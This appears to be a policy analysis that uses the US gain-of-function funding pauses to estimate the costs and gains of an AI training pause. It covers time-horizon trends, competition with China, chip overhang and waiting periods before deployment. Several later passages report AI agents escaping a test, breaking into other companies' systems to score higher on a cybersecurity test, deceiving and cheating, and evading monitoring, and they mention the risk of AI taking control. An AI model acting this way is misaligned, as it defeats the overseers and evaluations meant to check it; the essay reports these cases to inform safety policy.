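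| Estimate | Chance of a pandemic per laboratory per year | Chance over 35 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.35% to 3.5% |
| Klotz, with Gryphon's figures | 0.000018% | 0.0006% |
| Fouchier, for his own work | 0.000000003% | 0.0000001% |

Both sides would have predicted three years without an accident, with or without the pause. Even on the highest estimate, the chance that continued work would have caused no pandemic was more than 96%. The absence of smaller accidents is not much more informative. Lipsitch and Inglesby counted about one laboratory infection in 500 years of work, which gives a 7% chance of an infection in 35 years of work.

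The pause may still have been valuable. If a pandemic would kill 20 million people, a 0.35% chance of one amounts to 70,000 expected deaths. With the same death toll, Klotz's probability gives about 126, and Fouchier's gives far less than one. Depending on which estimate is right, the pause may have been one of the most valuable things NIH did in those years or may have achieved almost nothing, and we cannot tell which from the absence of accidents. The calculation also probably overstates the benefit, because some of the stopped projects were less dangerous than assumed and others went ahead later.

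COVID-19 doesn't settle the question either. None of the articles and reports that GAO reviewed in 2026 identified an accident or outbreak that had definitively resulted from this kind of research. One of its eight experts believed that gain-of-function research had caused COVID-19 "beyond a reasonable doubt", and another thought a laboratory accident was possible. If the first expert is right, the most serious accident occurred in a country where the US government could withhold its own funding but could not stop research funded by others. That would be a strong argument for wider oversight, but it would not show what the eleven American-funded projects would have done without the pause.

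### A second funding pause

A new policy was already due to replace the P3CO framework when President Trump took office again in January 2025. Congress had required it in December 2022. The provision, now in the U.S. Code as *Federally-funded Research with Enhanced Pathogens of Pandemic Potential*, set a deadline of 29 December 2023 and called for a review at least every four years. The Biden administration published the policy in May 2024, more than four months late. It was to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it.

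The day before, Trump ordered a new suspension and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). NIH stopped accepting applications for the research two days later, and in June it suspended funding for ongoing projects. The replacement policy came after 441 days.

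| | First pause | Second pause |
|---|---|---|
| Began | 17 October 2014 | 5 May 2025 |
| Planned time to a new policy | Less than a year | 120 days |
| Actual time to a new policy | 1,159 days | 441 days |
| Pathogens covered | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Any infectious agent or toxin |
| Projects stopped | 21 | 40 |
| Result | Funding allowed after case-by-case review | Funding banned for "dangerous" work, with outside review of uncertain cases |

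Both governments underestimated how long they needed. The first pause took more than three times the year officials had allowed, and the second took almost four times its 120 days. The outside board, the contractor and the symposia may explain part of the first delay, but writing the policy took another 574 days after the expert advice was ready. The 2025 order gave the job to the science office and the National Security Advisor, working with the funding agencies, and writing the policy still took well over a year. Officials planning another pause should probably allow at least a year to write the rule, however quickly they gather the evidence.

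The second pause also repeated, on a larger scale, the mistake made with the MERS mouse projects. About half of the 40 suspended projects concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Some others studied antibodies and had no direct connection to a pathogen. The policy's approval on 20 July 2026 did not release these projects, because NIH's notice to scientists, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, kept the paused work on hold until the agency set its own requirements. If that takes until the government's deadline in January 2027, the second pause will have lasted 621 days, just over half as long as the first.

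In other respects, officials had learned from the first attempt. The U.S. Government now specifies that research can "have the potential" for a dangerous result only if experts expect that result with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. This partly provides the standard that GAO asked for in 2023. The new review body must also publish its members' names and report each year on its recommendations.

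In 2016 the NSABB declined to list forbidden experiments. The 2026 policy does ban funding for seven kinds of result, but only when the research "could result in significant negative societal consequences". Under a footnote, reviewers must weigh those consequences against a project's contribution to vaccines and treatments. Much of the case-by-case judgement therefore remains, but reviewers now use it to decide whether the ban applies.

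This leaves scientists uncertain about what they may do. Lipsitch thought the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, believed the policy was meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology welcomed the attempt to hold other countries to American standards, but would have preferred funding for safer facilities and training to a ban, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

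### Did the settlement fail, or did politics overtake it?

One explanation for the second pause is that the 2017 framework had failed. The evaluation was late, a vague phrase still determined what HHS reviewed, and nobody had dealt with privately funded research. By early 2023, GAO and the NSABB, neither hostile to virology, had both found serious gaps. Congress had already ordered a replacement, and a Democratic administration wrote one. On this view, the framework would have been replaced whoever won the 2024 election.

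Others would say the politics of COVID-19 undid a reasonable compromise. When Trump signed the order, he implied that gain-of-function research might have caused the pandemic, according to Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025). Republicans had been trying to restrict the research since 2021. Several scientists had told Undark that the 2024 policy was a step in the right direction. A government that only wanted to correct the 2017 framework could have let that policy take effect.

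The two explanations account for different events. The framework's faults explain why the government decided to replace it, since most of the criticism came from people who wanted to improve the system and some of it predates the pandemic. COVID-19 better explains why a president cancelled the replacement a day before it began and suspended the research instead.

Better reviews might not have saved the 2017 framework, but they would have given its defenders more to cite in its favor. After seven years they could cite only four reviews, with no published reasons and no timely evaluation. The framework was also easy to abandon because it was a policy, not a law. Nicholas Evans, the ethicist who had drafted the Cambridge Working Group's statement, told Undark that compared with a federal law the 2024 policy was "like smoke". The short law that Congress passed in December 2022 has outlasted both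 policies. The White House missed the law's deadline, but the law still requires a policy and regular reviews, and the 2026 policy cites it as part of its authority.

### Recording the results of a training pause

Judging a training pause requires evidence collected before it begins. In 2014 nobody had reliable figures for laboratory infections, so nobody could have shown an improvement. Before an AI pause, an agency could test how often outside specialists manage to steal a model's weights and how often monitoring software misses a model's attempts to evade it, then repeat both tests when the pause ends. Catastrophes are too rare to count, but these failures are common enough in tests for evaluators to notice a change. The tests should stay the same, although a company that prepares for a particular test may improve its score without becoming safer.

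The agency would also need to record the kind of figures that HHS never published, including how many training runs companies proposed, changed to avoid review or withdrew, how many were refused, and how long each decision took. These figures would make a low number of refusals easier to interpret. Companies could report delayed products and departing staff as they happen, so that later estimates of the disruption would not depend on people's memories ten years afterwards. Developers in countries outside the pause would provide a rough comparison, though a pause might change their plans too.

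Someone other than the agency should evaluate the pause. Congress could use the law that authorises the pause to assign the job to GAO, give it access to the unredacted records, and set a date for a public report. Congress could also bar the agency from renewing the rule until that report is out.

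## Estimating what a training pause would cost and gain

The funding pause is a poor guide to the harms and benefits of an equally long AI training pause, because AI changes far more in three years than virology does. A virologist whose project stopped in 2014 could pursue much the same research question when funding returned in 2017.

### How much progress a pause would span

METR tracks AI progress by a model's time horizon. A model with a one-hour time horizon succeeds in half of its attempts at tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon on largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. Public models have reached time horizons of up to 27 hours.

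Dividing the length of a pause by 3.6 months gives the number of doublings it would span.

| Length of pause | Doublings | Growth in time horizon | Starting from 27 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 0.4 | 1.3-fold | 35 hours |
| Nine months, as planned in 2014 | 2.5 | About sixfold | About 150 hours, or nearly a month of full-time work |
| 38 months, as happened | 10.6 | About 1,500-fold | About 40,000 hours, or 20 years of full-time work |

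The 2014 review took about four times as long as officials had planned, so virologists lost about four times as much working time as planned. On METR's trend for the length of tasks AI can complete, the same overrun in a training pause would multiply the growth expected over that period by about 270.

The calculation assumes a constant doubling time, and small errors in it compound. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to complete tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. With a 10% error, estimated growth would range from five- to sevenfold over nine months, but from about 770- to 3,400-fold over 38 months. At the doubling time of about seven months seen from 2019 to 2025, growth over 38 months would be only 43-fold. The method is therefore useful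 for pauses lasting months, but its estimates for pauses lasting years are close to guesswork.

The trend could also speed up if AI takes over more of AI research, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now forecast that in 2027 a company will probably have AI systems it would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. Their forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown and rely on METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic.

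A longer time horizon also doesn't mean a proportionally more capable model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the 3-to-30-minute range, Fithian found a fairly regular relation between human time and difficulty for AI. "Sixfold" is therefore a reasonable description of the next nine months, but nobody has tested a model on a task that takes a person 20 years.

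AI time horizons also seem to be shorter in company work than in METR's tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolations were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. Naam is comparing tidy test tasks with messy requests from researchers, so METR's measurements may still be accurate for the tasks they cover. But a company that paused for nine months would probably give up less than a sixfold gain in useful work.

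### Who stops

If a pause binds every developer and halts research as well as training, a nine-month pause delays the frontier by nine months and no developer falls behind the others. If only one company pauses, its rivals keep advancing at the same rate. The frontier is then delayed only until the company resumes or its nearest rival catches up, so the delay is the length of the pause or of the company's lead, whichever is shorter.

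The table below applies this to Amodei's estimates that leading American companies are at most a few months apart (three in the table) and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese companies.

| Who stops | Length | Delay to the frontier | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every developer | Nine months | Nine months | Unchanged |
| One company, three months ahead | Six weeks | Six weeks | Six weeks ahead |
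| One company, three months ahead | Nine months | Three months | Six months behind |
| One company, three months ahead | 38 months | Three months | 35 months behind |
| All American companies | Nine months | Six to nine months | From three months behind China to three months ahead |
| All American companies | 38 months | Six to 12 months | 26 to 32 months behind China |

At METR's rate, a company six months behind faces a rival whose model handles tasks three times as long. A company with no lead does not delay the frontier by pausing, however long it stops. Anthropic may have been in that position in November 2026, when its best public model was roughly tied with OpenAI's.

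Anthropic argued that a laboratory pausing alone would fall behind without achieving its safety aims, according to Fudan University's summary of one of the company's reports. It proposed instead that well-resourced laboratories in several countries stop together, with effective verification. It offered arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that this was a genuine call to slow down and thought Amodei wanted to continue at full speed. A condition that is very hard to meet can serve as an excuse not to pause, but the reasoning in the table holds whatever Anthropic's motives are.

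### Why six weeks may gain only two or three days

The delays in that table are upper limits because they assume a company stops everything. Anthropic delayed only the pretraining of its next model. Lifland reports this will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6% of the six weeks.

The figure comes from the AI Futures Project's simulation of AI research, in which better models speed up work on their successors. It is the median estimate of how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive because of the delay. Lifland thinks the simulation slightly underestimates the effect.

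The result is small mainly because research continues during the pause. The run that starts in January can use training methods that Anthropic's researchers had not found in November. The company can also continue reinforcement learning on models it has already pretrained. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches models to write code and solve science problems. Those skills make a model useful for building the next one.

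Amodei, who expects smaller-scale research to recover only part of the lost time, is more optimistic. He may mean the date of Anthropic's next model, while Lifland is estimating when AI becomes dangerous, and a pause could delay the first by weeks and the second by days. The simulation also assumes that research and development continue, and Lifland does not mention the more than 100 technical employees whom Anthropic is reassigning. Rojas reports that they come from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models). RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, argued that this makes Anthropic's decision more than a delay. Losing those people should slow capabilities research, so the pause and the reassignments together may gain more than two or three days.

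In the same simulation, a waiting period has much larger effects. During this period, a company may not use a new model in research on later ones. The results below assume the rule applies to every new model as AI research speeds up.

| Measure | Delay until AI automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About two weeks | About four weeks |
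| 60- to 90-day wait | About two months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

A 14-day wait has a larger effect than a single 42-day delay because it recurs with each model and the lost time accumulates. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability. They estimated that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Their results agree with Lifland's but don't independently confirm them, because both used the same model.

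Gould and Bostock stress how small this delay is. During each wait, researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain "even an extra year or two". If the delay kept growing in proportion to the wait, gaining one year would take a wait of almost six months. The AI Futures Project has discussed a stricter rule, under which only AI trained at least nine months earlier could help with AI research.

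The gain-of-function pause is a misleading guide to the costs and gains of a training pause. When NIH withheld money, the expensive and dangerous part of the work stopped, and laboratories had few other ways to make a virus more transmissible. An AI company that stopped pretraining would still have several ways to make its models more capable.

### Idle chips and delayed benefits

If a training pause left chips unused, the owners would lose part of their value. In August 2025 Jensen Huang, who runs the chip designer Nvidia, told investors that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion, about $35 billion of it for Nvidia's equipment. Spread over a working life of five years, that equipment costs about $7 billion a year, or $19 million a day. Leaving it idle would waste about:

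- $0.8 billion in six weeks
- $5 billion in nine months
- $22 billion in 38 months, by which time newer chips would have made much of it obsolete

These figures are for one large site, and a big developer may have several. They are also close to a worst case, because idle chips use little electricity and a company can usually use them for something else. If it rents them out or uses them to serve customers, it loses only the difference between that income and what the training would have earned.

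A company that pauses alone may lose more by selling an outdated model. Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its delay, but that evidence is too weak to put a figure on the loss.

A pause could do far more harm by delaying AI's benefits than by leaving chips idle. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biomedical progress into 5 to 10. He runs an AI company and may be too hopeful, but the case for speed does not depend on his exact figures. If future models led to treatments that prevented a million deaths a year, delaying those treatments by nine months would result in 750,000 more deaths.

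A supporter of a pause would weigh this against the chance that AI kills everyone, or about 8.2 billion people. If we count only people now alive, the pause would be expected to save as many lives as it loses if it lowers that chance by 0.009 percentage points, or one in 11,000. If the treatments prevented 30 million deaths a year, roughly half of all deaths, the pause would have to lower the chance by about 0.27 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk from AI at several per cent, and thinks nine months of work could remove a tenth of it, will consider the pause worthwhile in either case.

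But the calculation works only if the pause lowers the risk. If it gives the lead to a careless developer, people wait longer for the treatments and face more danger. The length of the real delay also matters, because a pause that postpones dangerous capabilities by two or three days probably postpones the medical benefits by about as little.

### The argument about rivals

Opponents argue that the companies and countries most willing to stop are the ones that should not fall behind. Anthropic writes that democracies hold a substantial lead in computing power and that their task is largely to avoid squandering it. If China is six months behind, a nine-month American pause would lose that lead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how each company has reason to race whatever the others do, though all might be better off if they all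 slowed down. The first company to stop would probably be the one most worried about safety, and its customers and investors could then move to a less careful competitor.

Supporters answer that Chinese developers depend heavily on American technology. According to The Decoder, an analysis cited by Anthropic projects that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will reach only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese laboratories still stay close to the frontier, which Anthropic attributes partly to smuggled chips, access to American computing power through data centres abroad, and distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. All of these depend on American products, so an American pause should slow Chinese developers too.

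How much it would slow Chinese companies is uncertain. China has more computing power than Huawei's 4% suggests, because that figure excludes all the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies own or rent. Even if slowed, these companies would gain on an American industry that had stopped completely.

Some replies to the concern about losing to China support only measures milder than a pause. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* defends safety regulation, but the bills it discusses focus on measures such as requiring the biggest companies to disclose the rules they give their models. Such disclosure takes a developer very little time, while a nine-month halt could use up the entire US lead.

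The strongest argument for a pause is that no smaller measure gives safety researchers enough time. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, thinks AI could take control from humans within 6 to 12 months. Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and argues that the driver needs to stop the car. He first thought Amodei was offering to slow to 50, but revised that to 85 after seeing the 14-day wait.

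Lifland expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so he wants an American pause to result in an agreement between the two countries. In July 2026 his group published a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, which Axios' *First look* (2026) describes.

Amodei's own figures also support seeking an agreement with China. If safety work needs an extra year or two and the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, American companies would lose the lead by taking all that time unless Chinese companies slowed down too. Amodei supports export controls but also calls for coordination with China on safety. He and Lifland disagree mainly about how much time the safety work needs, and neither can cite a past case of someone making such a system safe.

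Sam Altman said the July attack on Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause its training, and the company paused again in September. By mid-November its newest model had roughly matched Anthropic's, so OpenAI evidently kept its competitive position despite the two pauses. This evidence covers only short pauses by one company, and nobody has tried a nine-month halt.

### Chips and ideas that accumulate

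Opponents also expect progress to jump when a pause ends. While training is stopped, factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding better methods, and the first training run after the pause can use both. This stored-up potential is called an overhang.

The size of a pause's effect depends on what work the pause allows to continue. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computation used to train leading models was growing four to five times a year. Better methods were also cutting the computation needed for a given result about threefold a year. If we take the two rates as 4.5 and 3, the effective size of a training run grows by a factor of 13.5 a year, or about seven in nine months.

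| What continues during a nine-month pause | Effective size of the first run afterwards | Delay that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases and research | 7 times the last run | None |
| Chip purchases only | 3 times | About four months |
| Research only | 2.3 times | About five months |
| Neither | Same as the last run | Nine months |

The last column assumes that a company can use the whole backlog at once, which is too pessimistic about the pause. Engineers need time to get a much larger run working, and they can test some methods only at full scale. Companies might also buy fewer chips if they could not train on them. But AI now speeds up the search for better methods, so ideas may accumulate faster than they did in 2024.

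Virology research did not jump ahead when the funding pause ended, but this is false reassurance about what would follow a pause in AI training. AI developers might gain equipment or staff during a pause, whereas virology laboratories did not, and several of their stopped projects never resumed.

An overhang is dangerous as well as inconvenient. Without a pause, evaluators see models improve in small steps and can notice a new problem while it is small. After a nine-month pause, the first new model could be a larger improvement than any they had seen. Supporters can reply that this is a reason to lift the pause gradually. An agency could limit the first training run to one modestly larger than the last before the pause, and raise the limit after evaluators have tested the resulting model.

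Another option is to let training continue but delay the use of the resulting models. annawang (2026) prefers this in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* because delaying training creates an overhang of methods. Under the proposal, a developer regularly saves a copy of the model during training and gives an auditor a hash of it, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the weights. For a set number of days, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90, the developer may use that copy only for safety testing. The auditor could allow earlier use in an emergency, such as when a patched model is needed to stop a harmful one.

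Pausing after a model is trained, rather than before, gives safety researchers a new model to study. But during the wait, someone could steal the dangerous model, or it could escape from a test, as OpenAI's agents did in July. The choice therefore depends partly on the company's security. A company that cannot protect a new model's weights should delay the training run. Anthropic delayed a run partly for this reason.

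### Safety work without a newer model

The time gained by a pause is valuable only if somebody uses it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that companies should spend it on serious preventative controls, which "still seem to be missing". He also wanted slowdowns to be predictable and verifiable across the industry instead of decided case by case.

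Much of that work doesn't require a newer model. Security engineers can protect weights and hire outsiders to try to steal them. Researchers can investigate failures that have already happened, such as the July attack, in which agents broke into other companies' systems to score higher on a cybersecurity test. They can study the internal workings of existing models to learn why they deceive people or cheat. They can also deliberately train small models to misbehave and check whether their monitoring detects it. An agency can write standards and train inspectors during the pause.

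Existing models can also do some of the work. METR found the speed-up at Anthropic in well-specified tasks, and finding software vulnerabilities is one such task. Answers are much harder to grade when the question is whether a model behaves well because it shares its developers' aims or because it has noticed a test. AI may therefore help least with that question, which is the most important one. Lifland calls the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI "nebulous".

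Researchers cannot use a pause to find problems that only appear in more capable models. The proposal to delay internal use lists failures in large groups of agents, in very long tasks and in models with lasting memory, all of which may take longer to detect as models improve. A method that works on today's models might also fail on the next one, and researchers cannot test this until that model exists. Amodei made a similar objection to the 2023 proposal, but researchers have far more to study now because today's models can plan, deceive and work for hours without help. In a long pause, researchers would probably still learn less over time as they worked through the problems they could reproduce.

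A company can also do more safety work without pausing. One hundred people working for six weeks do about 12 person-years of work, and Anthropic could have reassigned them while training continued. But a delay, unlike extra staff, lets the company finish the new protections before there is a new model to steal.

The funding pause shows the risk of not planning which research to do during a pause. It ended without good data on how laboratory accidents happen, even though researchers could have collected that data without using enhanced viruses.
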